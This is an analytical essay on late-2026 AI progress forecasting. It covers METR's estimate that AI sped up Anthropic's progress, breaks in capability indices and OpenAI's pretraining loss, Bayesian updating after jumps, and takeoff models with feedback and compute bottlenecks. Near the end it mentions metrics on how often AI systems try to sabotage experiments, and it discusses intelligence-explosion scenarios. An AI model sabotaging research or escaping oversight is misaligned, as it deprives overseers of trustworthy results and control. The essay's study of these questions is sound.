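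In November, dprkay (2026), a reader of METR's report, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a combination of a step at Mythos Preview and a subsequent slope 1.63 times the old one fits the scores quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the figure only to 1.69. On this reading, much of what looks like a doubling is a single step, and progress sped up by about two-thirds.

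The main argument for a step is the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. If better methods alone explained Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic used unusually little computing power for Opus 4.7. METR's finding about computing power may not rule out a step, because a company can train one much larger model while its spending grows at the usual rate.

Later Opus models have nearly caught up with the Mythos line. In dprkay's version of the chart, Opus 5.5 is close to that line, and Opus models have recently risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. At those rates, April's 4.8-point gap would close in seven to ten months. One possible reason for the faster rise is that Anthropic can now use Mythos models to train smaller ones. If so, the faster rise is partly temporary, and a forecaster who extended it would overestimate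 future progress.

The unreleased models provide less evidence than their number suggests. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same model. The scores in each pair differ by less than 2 points, and an error in one would probably affect the other. dprkay accepts that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. dprkay also suspects that capability indices tend to form straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

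### One late speed-up per company?

After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist accepted the steeper slope but disputed its cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The 2024 break in the public ECI, nostalgebraist pointed out, was really a break in OpenAI's trend. OpenAI roughly doubled its pace when it introduced reasoning models and soon led the field, so its trend became the frontier trend. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but they do show an increase in pace, also about twofold, in late 2025. It appears in both the public scores and the AECI.

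Each company's rate of progress doubled only once, at a different time. If AI assistance had doubled the field's speed a second time, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's break is the same one OpenAI had earlier, caused by training reasoning on a large scale. Nobody credited the 2024 break to AI coding assistants, because they were not yet good enough.

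This explains why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. It is also hard to reconcile with METR's 80%. If reasoning training permanently doubled Anthropic's pace, as it apparently did OpenAI's, it would leave almost none of a 1.9-fold speed-up for AI assistance to explain. Both can be right only if the gains from reasoning training faded at about the time that AI assistance became important. METR had access to evidence that might show this, but outsiders cannot see it.

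Combining companies can also mislead. A frontier line can hide one company's acceleration while another company leads, and a total can accelerate even when no single company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a larger part of it.

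### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct piece a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69.

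In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same set of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures give competitors a clearer view of the company's position but that shared safety measures are more urgent.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give ratios of about four to ten.

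The forum user gw (2026) replied in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explained most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name of a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company fixed its problems, it could apply the ideas it had accumulated and then quickly train larger models on computing power it had not been able to use well. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

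A backlog can make the new rate of progress many times the old one without much change in the underlying pace. Suppose OpenAI's research would normally reduce the loss by 0.059 a year, but during two bad years the loss fell by only 0.022 a year. The shortfall is then about 0.073. If the company made this up in nine months while also progressing at its normal pace, the loss would fall by 0.117, or 0.156 a year, which matches the observed rate. Once the backlog ran out, the rate would return to 0.059. The chart would look like a sevenfold change in slope during the catch-up, and later like a level shift.

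Anthropic's data are consistent with this. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data. METR says part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the sizes of their losses are not comparable.

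### Why capability indices did not break with the loss

METR found no break in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI, at the time when OpenAI's models may have suddenly become much better at predicting text. One might expect such an improvement to make their benchmark scores jump too. A rough comparison of ECI records is consistent with this finding. The record rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 17 points a year. Over the following year it rose to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 20 points a year. The uncertainty in the Gemini score alone could account for this increase of about a fifth in the pace.

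Capability can rise while loss stays about the same because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice tasks and developers reward success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 17 points a year, that difference is more than 15 months of progress that doesn't appear in the loss curve. Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability at Anthropic while hardly changing the loss.

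On December 5, three contributors to METR's November capability update proposed a more specific explanation in a METR research note, which received less review than METR's full reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the text they write while working through a problem. A model can improve on benchmarks by predicting text better or by making better use of a long answer. The balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI, and both indices let models write as much as they need.

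For the indices to stay on a straight line, however, gains from longer answers must have slowed about when gains from pretraining sped up. This could happen if a company moved staff and computing power from longer answers to pretraining, but the note offers this only as a hypothesis. The delay between pretraining a model and releasing it can't explain the difference, since the loss chart also uses release dates.

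### The shape of each series

The table gives the shape that fits each series best by early December 2026.

| Series | Best-supported shape | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Public ECI, 2024 | Level shift and slope change together | Several smooth curves fit almost as well |
| Public ECI, 2026 | No clear break | Only a few new records since late 2025 |
| AECI | Slope change from late 2025, perhaps with a step in April | Few independent scores, and a ratio of 1.1 in some analyses |
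| METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview | None | The tasks were too short to measure a jump |
| WeirdML | No break | Only a year of data from before reasoning models |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Slope change from February 2026 | A temporary backlog would look the same so far |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Weak slope change in 2026 | The break is hard to date |

On the day the April jump was announced, it could have been an outlier, a level shift or a faster trend, and the choice of breakpoint alone could change the apparent speed-up from less than twofold to more than fourfold. Nine days later, Opus 4.7 made an outlier look like the best explanation. By November, both that explanation and a pure level shift had failed, because later Opus models had approached the Mythos line and newer Mythos models had moved further above the old trend.

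The mistake in April was to treat a model from a smaller product line as a second measurement of the same thing. A forecaster who had waited for the next Mythos model, or compared each Opus model only with earlier Opus models, would have had less reason to expect a return to the old trend. The most extreme early estimate, a slope 4.3 times the old one, was also wrong. It would have put Anthropic's models about 25 points above the old trend after six months, but METR's trend puts them only about 14 points above it.

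The best current estimate is that Anthropic's progress on its own index sped up by 1.6 to 1.9 times. The lower figure applies if Mythos Preview was also a step. METR, dprkay and nostalgebraist all accept some lasting increase in the company's pace, but they disagree about how much of it came from AI, and the scores alone are not enough to tell.

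## Should someone who expected jumps update when one arrives?

After METR published its estimate for Anthropic in November 2026, some forecasters brought their dates forward by years, while others who accepted the same findings hardly changed theirs. Both reactions can be reasonable, because how much a forecaster should update after a jump depends on what they believed before it.

### The case for staying calm

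According to a common argument, a dramatic event should barely change the views of anyone who had thought about such events in advance. On this view, most kinds of extreme event happen at some rate, which people can estimate from the historical record, and a sensible forecaster already expects the largest ones occasionally, even if none has happened yet. When one does happen, it adds a single observation to the record, so the estimated rate should change only a little, and so should any plans based on it. For example, a government that expected an attack like September 11 about once in fifty years should have paid for suitable defenses beforehand, so the attack itself would be no reason to spend more.

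People who make this argument allow exceptions. If the forecaster thought the event practically impossible, one occurrence calls for a large change. An event may also remind a forecaster to add years of neglected data to an old estimate, or it may reveal a new cause that was absent from the record. Some events teach us about a particular person or mechanism instead of a rate, as when a new business partner steals at the first opportunity. An event can also be a reason to act even if nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. A city still needs help after a hurricane, and a dramatic event can make political action possible because many people become willing to act at once.

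The main objection to this argument is that most people had no estimate beforehand of how likely such an event was. In August 2001, few New Yorkers could have given a yearly probability for an attack that killed thousands. After the September 11 attacks, they were forming an estimate for the first time, so a large change of view could be correct. The argument is therefore more useful as advice on preparing for rare events than as a rule for reacting to them.

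A dramatic event can also provide more information than a single observation normally would, because investigators study it far more closely than an ordinary event and may learn about its cause as well as the rate of such events. Events may also affect one another. A successful attack can inspire imitators, and an AI company's rivals can learn what to copy from its jump.

### How far a jump should move a forecast

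Suppose a forecaster considers two models of AI progress equally probable. The chance of a jump each year is 20% under the frequent-jump model and 2% under the rare-jump model. The forecaster's probability of a jump next year is then 11%, the average of the two.

A jump is ten times as probable under the frequent-jump model, so if one arrives, the forecaster's belief in that model rises from 50% to 91%, and the chance of another jump next year rises to 18%. A quiet year is slightly more probable under the rare-jump model (98%, compared with 80%). If the year is quiet, belief in the frequent-jump model falls to 45%, and the chance of a jump next year falls to 10%.

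The table repeats the calculation for forecasters with other starting beliefs.

| Initial belief in frequent jumps | Chance of a jump next year, before | After a jump | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 19.1% | 19.9% | 18.9% |

All three forecasters use the same likelihood ratio of 10. The one who began at 95% hardly changes their forecast, as the argument for staying calm recommends, even though a jump that year was unlikely. The one who began at 5% should nearly triple their forecast.

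However, expecting jumps justifies a small update only if the forecaster is also confident about how often they occur. Someone who expects a jump in 20% of years because one occurred in the last five years should raise the estimate to two in six, or 33%, if another occurs the next year. If the 20% estimate came from 20 jumps in 100 years, another jump the next year should raise it only to 21 in 101, or 20.8%.

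The table also illustrates a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Before the evidence arrives, the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current belief. For a hypothesis H and possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

The forecaster who starts at 50% has an 11% chance of moving to 91% and an 89% chance of moving to 45%. Multiplying each new estimate by its chance gives 10% and 40%, which add up to the original 50%.

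A forecaster who would become more confident that jumps are frequent after seeing one should therefore become slightly less confident after each year without one. The downward changes are easy to overlook because they are small. Starting from even odds that jumps are frequent, a jump raises the forecast probability of a jump next year by 7.4 percentage points, whereas a quiet year lowers it by 0.9.

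### Why a justified change can last

After the jump, the forecaster who began at even odds would need more than 11 quiet years in a row to return to 50%. If the two models instead gave jumps yearly chances of 2% and 0.2%, a jump would still have a likelihood ratio of 10, but undoing its effect would take about 127 quiet years. A quiet year would then be very probable under both models, so it would do little to distinguish them.

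In 2020, the economists Julian Kozlowski, Laura Veldkamp and Venky Venkateswaran used this reasoning to explain why US output stayed below its old trend long after the 2008 financial crisis. In their model, people keep re-estimating the distribution of economic shocks from all the data so far. A crisis that had looked almost impossible raises their estimate of the chance of another. Because the crisis stays in the data, that estimate remains higher than before even after the economy calms down, and businesses go on investing less.

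In 2014, the economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in the United States rose sharply in the year after a large regional flood, then steadily fell back to their old level. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that weren't flooded but shared a television market with places that were. He found that the pattern best fitted a model in which people learn from a flood but later forget it, or know little about earlier floods. A few years without a flood are too little evidence to justify the decline in purchases.

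Giving an old event less weight over time can be rational if the process changes. A new levee makes an old flood less relevant, and AI companies replace their methods within a few years. An AI jump from 2026 may deserve less weight by 2030 for that reason, but not merely because a few releases since then were unremarkable.

### How forecasters reacted in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of this change to smaller expected speed-ups in AI research before full automation.

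By April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved back toward earlier dates. They were forecasting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed, and because of Claude Opus 4.6, he now thought an Automated Coder would need a shorter time horizon than he had before.

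In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates overall and somewhat more confidence in them. These were their forecasts for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
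| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, all of them expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder because the AI must match the best human teams in research judgment as well as write the code. Lifland's median therefore moved earlier by at least two years and Halstead's by at least one. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

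METR's report was the largest single reason for the revision by Lifland and colleagues. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, their reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027.

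Their methods gave different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Extending recent progress in research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028.

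The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his views. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says that people who made a major update were probably wise to, but he thinks that needing one reveals an earlier mistake. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, published six weeks before, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Another Anthropic system card had already reported that the AECI's slope had increased about 1.7 times, compared with METR's figure of 1.9. Yet Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

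A large update does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake. The one in the earlier example moved from 50% to 91% without making one, and events with a 4% probability do happen. A long series of revisions in the same direction would be better evidence of bias, but the AI Futures Project's recent record is too short to show much, with one large move toward later dates and three toward earlier ones. Mowshowitz has a stronger argument about the information that was already public. Anyone who gave METR's estimate great weight in November was wrong to ignore Anthropic's similar one in September.

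He also thinks some people updated too much. Later that month, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Was the evidence strong enough?

A forecaster's earlier and later probabilities imply a likelihood ratio. Suppose that "likely" in 2027 means a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year. The ratio needed to get there depends on the starting point:

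| Probability in August | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 10% | 13.5 |

Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his probability for the end of 2027 was below 50%, and he needed only a modest ratio. Lifland had given a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would exist by June 2027. His starting probability for this harder milestone was probably close to 10%, so he needed a ratio of ten or more.

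A confirmed 1.7-fold speed-up could easily supply such a ratio, but we have only a report of one. A forecaster who fully trusted the August model would have given the speed-up a 4% chance. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting it if it was real and a 10% chance if it was not, perhaps because better training methods had caused the gains. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises the probability of the speed-up only to 25%. Raising it to 80% would take a ratio of 96, so METR's chance of a false report would have to be below 1%.

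METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI is a guess based largely on redacted evidence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that computing power for experiments may also have driven the acceleration. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause.

However, a forecaster could have had doubts about the August model. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of a speed-up this large if it was. The initial probability of the speed-up is then about 9% instead of 4%, and the same report raises it to 45%. The report also raises the probability that the model was badly wrong from 20% to about 38%. This is the exception for events that expose a flaw in a model. Lifland and colleagues looked for such flaws but reached no strong conclusion about which ones mattered.

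*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. She estimates that AI would now have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report that it makes them about twelve times as productive. A twelvefold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast under the assumptions Anthropic used in April, or 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's. This is consistent with a 1.7-fold speed-up, but staff may overestimate their own gains, and their reports come from the same company as METR's data.

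Part of the revision doesn't depend on what caused the acceleration. 凤凰网 reports that the AI Futures Project distinguishes between the 1.9-fold increase in slope, which a public chart supports, and the 80% and 1.7 figures, which have much less public evidence. The straight-line forecast of July or September 2027 requires only that the recent pace continue, while the February date requires AI to have caused most of the increase. A reader with only the public evidence therefore has more reason to accept the later dates, though even those depend on an uncertain slope.

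The 35–65% forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything depends on the further assumption that an AI that excels at research will soon lead to one that excels at everything else, as it does in the AI Futures Project's model. Tadepalli points out that people with later forecasts usually reject this assumption because they expect slow data collection to delay progress in other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its findings provide no evidence about how long that delay would be.

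## Which observations would separate rival models of takeoff?

Most of the forecasters who disagreed about METR's November report accept that progress at Anthropic has sped up. They disagree about what caused this and whether it will continue to speed up progress. Takeoff models also differ on these points, so evidence about causes can help to choose between them even when the scores cannot.

### Four explanations for growth

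The simplest view is that capability grows because companies keep adding chips, researchers and data. If so, progress stays steady as long as those inputs grow at their usual rate. Anyone who extends a straight line on a capability chart relies on this view, though few researchers defend it without qualification. Tadepalli's suggestion that extra computing power for experiments drove Anthropic's acceleration is a version of it, since it attributes faster progress to faster growth in inputs.

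In other models of takeoff, a company's scores occasionally rise quickly for a while because it finds a new method or puts idle computing power and unused ideas to work. nostalgebraist explains Anthropic's faster trend this way, attributing it to the late arrival of large-scale reasoning training. gw attributes the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss to a two-year backlog.

Some economists and AI researchers agree that AI speeds up AI research but expect a bottleneck, usually computing power for experiments, to limit the effect. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have defended this view, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites them when it warns that bottlenecks could dampen any acceleration.

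The AI Futures Project is more confident that feedback will be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, three of its members, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a Superhuman AI Researcher. That system could then most likely build smarter AIs, even if companies agreed to stop improving pretraining loss.

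### The older dispute over gradual and sudden takeoff

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued for years about how sudden takeoff would be. In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because people should already be using a slightly weaker AI before one that is very good at improving AI arrives. Yudkowsky replied that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees even though the differences between their brains are fairly small. He argued that AI might likewise have little economic effect until shortly before it became overwhelming.

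Their dispute doesn't match the divisions among the four views, since both men expected AI to speed up AI research eventually. Christiano's position is compatible with either kind of feedback, as long as it starts weakly and builds up. Yudkowsky expected both strong feedback and large lumps. A capability chart that bends gradually upward would therefore favor Christiano's position, but it wouldn't show whether a bottleneck lies ahead.

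In 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. At 8% and 16%, this result favors Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of only 2.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Researchers often summarize the strength of the feedback with a number r: how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is the efficiency of the software and E is all the research effort so far,

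S is proportional to E^r.

Suppose AI systems have taken over all AI research and the supply of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so the effort per month, dE/dt, is proportional to S. The growth rate of the software is then

(dS/dt)/S = r × (dE/dt)/E, which is proportional to E^(r − 1).

As effort accumulates, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1 and falls if r is below 1.

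The same result follows from looking at one doubling at a time. Each doubling of S doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort, because the easiest ideas have gone. With r = 0.7 the next doubling takes 2.7 times the effort, and a doubled workforce needs 1.35 times as long to supply it. With r = 1.3 it takes only 1.7 times the effort, so the workforce finishes in 0.85 of the time. If the first doubling takes six months, the run continues like this:

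| Doubling of software | Months with r = 0.7 | Months with r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Third | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 3.2 |
| Tenth | 87 | 1.4 |

After two doublings the slower run is only three months behind, so even a year of data collected after full automation might not show whether r is above or below 1. With r = 1.3, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to apply.

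Estimating r beforehand is also difficult. The common method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2026) explains why this overstates r. Some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so part of the measured efficiency growth comes from training runs getting larger. Training runs would hardly grow if the supply of chips were fixed.

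In Davidson's invented example, a company's 2026 model uses three times the computing power of its 2025 model. The 2025 algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 model's computing power to match it, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 level of computing power, however, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. If research inputs tripled over that year, correcting for this difference would lower the estimate of r from 1.10 to 0.83. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because he guesses that companies measure their gains every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. Even a small correction matters, though, if r is close to 1.

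### How a compute bottleneck changes the result

So far, twice the AI labor has meant twice the research. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which computing power for experiments matters too:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45,

with labor and compute both measured relative to their old levels. If AI makes researchers 2.83 times as productive, research goes 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes a 3.5-fold gain in productivity.

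With a fixed supply of chips, research effort now grows only as S^0.55. Growth accelerates only if 0.55 × r is above 1, so r must be above about 1.8. With r = 1.3, each doubling would take 1.16 times as long as the one before. However, more efficient software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would let the same chips run more experiments and move the threshold back toward 1.

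In Greenblatt's formula, enough labor can always make up for scarce computing power. A stricter model puts a ceiling on research speed. If AI multiplies research labor by L, the computing power for experiments stays the same and both inputs have equal weight, then

research speed = [½L^(−q) + ½]^(−1/q).

A larger q makes computing power harder to replace, and the speed can never exceed a ceiling of 2^(1/q). The table compares ceilings of 5 and 2 with the case with no ceiling, where the speed is the square root of L.

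| Increase in research labor | No ceiling | Ceiling of 5 | Ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

At a fourfold increase the three cases are almost the same, and at a hundredfold increase they differ by up to a factor of five. So early success in speeding up research is weak evidence that no ceiling lies ahead. Once research reaches a ceiling, each doubling of the software takes longer than the last, whatever the value of r.

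Company records can rule out some bottlenecks. Kwa notes that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding used to take half of their time and the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled their output. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, but Kwa's rough adjustment for this still leaves a 4.4-fold increase. Some of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa's argument concerns coding and other research tasks, so it doesn't show whether chips are a bottleneck.

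### What each view predicts

The table lists what a forecaster would expect under each view. Some entries are inferences, because few people who hold these views have made predictions this specific.

| Observation | Steady inputs | Lumps | Feedback with a bottleneck | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large jump (weak test) | Rare | Expected occasionally | Possible | Possible |
| A year of faster progress (weak test) | Only if inputs grow faster | Possible during a catch-up | Expected | Expected |
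| Releases after a jump | Return to the old line | Settle back to the old pace at a higher level | Speed up, then level off | Keep speeding up |
| Jumps at several companies | Only when inputs jump for all of them | One after another, as each adopts the method | Each speeds up as its own AI tools improve | The leader may pull away |
| Gains with compute held fixed | Modest and steady | Bursts after new methods | Speed up, then slow | Keep speeding up |
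| Timing against internal AI use | No link | Gains follow a new method or larger run | Gains follow better internal AI, with a shrinking effect | Gains follow better internal AI, with a growing effect |
| Work that is hard to check | Improves at its usual pace | Lags if the new method needs checkable answers | Lags and may become the bottleneck | Eventually speeds up too |

A single large jump mainly counts against steady growth and does little to distinguish the other three models. Suppose the chance of such a jump in a given year is 10% under steady inputs, 40% under lumps, 40% under feedback with a bottleneck and 50% under strong feedback. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in all four would, after seeing one jump, hold them at about 7%, 29%, 29% and 36% respectively.

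Suppose that efficiency gains at fixed computing power keep speeding up for two years, and that the probability of this was 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% under the four views. If the two observations are independent under each view, the forecaster's probabilities for the views become about 1%, 9%, 19% and 71%. The second observation is more informative than the first because its probability differs more between the views. All these probabilities are invented.

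Comparing companies would test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from reasoning training, so a second lasting break in its capability trend would need another cause, and AI assistance would be an obvious candidate. If a company with weak AI tools sped up soon after adopting large-scale reasoning training, that would be evidence that the training caused the speed-up.

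A rough version of the timing test is already possible. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If half of research time used to go to coding and Greenblatt's formula holds, AI coding made research about 1.3, then 1.6, then 1.8 times as fast. An acceleration mainly from AI coding should therefore have built up over several quarters, with some delay before it reached new models. A new training method could instead produce a single break followed by a steady slope.

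Anthropic's capability chart has too few independent scores to distinguish these shapes, though the low figure for late 2025 fits METR's judgment that other factors probably contributed then. The views can also be combined, as when dprkay reads Mythos Preview as a step followed by a faster trend.

Work that is hard to check matters because it makes up much of research. For example, nobody can immediately grade a decision about which experiment should get a month of scarce computing power. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's April system card described AI's help as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. If that stayed true, people would still have to make the main decisions and would become the bottleneck.

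### Davidson's reading of METR's estimate

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: higher capability provides more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort raises capability again. METR's November estimate affects each link differently.

Davidson changed his mind most about how much extra labor a gain in capability produces. During the period METR studied, Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected so much extra labor to require a much larger rise.

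Davidson updated only slightly on how much labor adds to total effort. A strong bottleneck view predicts that extra labor hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster, yet progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. On November 12, Davidson wrote that this ruled out strong bottleneck views, but six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme one. The later claim is more defensible because METR's attribution of the speedup to AI is a guess, and because the view Davidson finds more plausible, that bottlenecks cap progress at several times today's pace, remains untested.

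Cotra explains that capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling overall progress through software alone would require software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A ceiling of 2 on research speed wouldn't allow that, but a ceiling of 5 would.

Davidson thinks AI progress has become somewhat easier, so that doubling effort increased capability more than he expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration needs another explanation. Unless hiring or the growth of computing power for experiments also sped up, the remaining explanation is that the same research effort now produces more progress, which would also strengthen the feedback loop.

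The argument is weaker if the extra gain was a one-time jump. Reasoning training could have raised the return on one year's research without raising the return on the next, and r after full automation depends on the returns on later research. Davidson himself considers the overall evidence for an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth after full automation, far from overwhelming.

Cotra's analysis also implies a test for the coming year. Ideas get harder to find and the human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI assistance must keep increasing to maintain the doubled pace. If AI caused the doubling and its contribution stops growing, progress should slow again. If progress stays fast anyway, something else is probably driving it.

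### Data that would explain the break in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham discuss what further data would help to interpret the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss. If OpenAI published the training compute of each of its 13 models, outsiders could see how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Knowing when its researchers found each improvement would help to judge the competing explanations for the rest. Ideas from 2024 that first reached a model in 2026 would support gw's backlog explanation, whereas recent ideas that AI systems helped to find would support the feedback explanation.

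The break could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, but doubts it himself. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model predicts, and the published losses may not be corrected for the change. That change came long before the 2026 break, so it could distort the earlier slope more than the later one. The test also used little text. Repeating the measurement on more text, and reporting loss per character instead of per piece, would address both problems.

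Loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, as Kaplan notes, but even a perfect loss series would not show any feedback that works through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed pacing development by limiting pretraining loss. Such a limit would incidentally test whether pretraining explains accelerating capability. If capability kept accelerating under the limit, pretraining could not be the cause. Larsen and colleagues warn, though, that companies would accumulate unused algorithms while the limit was in place. Lifting it could then produce a rapid jump, which a forecaster should attribute to those accumulated algorithms.

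### Metrics and experiments

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Others could help to separate the takeoff models:

| Metric | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Whether efficiency gains are speeding up | Larger training runs can inflate the gains |
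| Division of compute between activities | Whether AI research assistants use a growing share | Heavy use need not mean useful work |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | The share also rises if a company simply buys more chips |
| Controlled comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | How much AI adds to research output | Expensive, and dependent on the tasks chosen |
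| Staff surveys | Where researchers find AI useful | Staff may misjudge their own gains |

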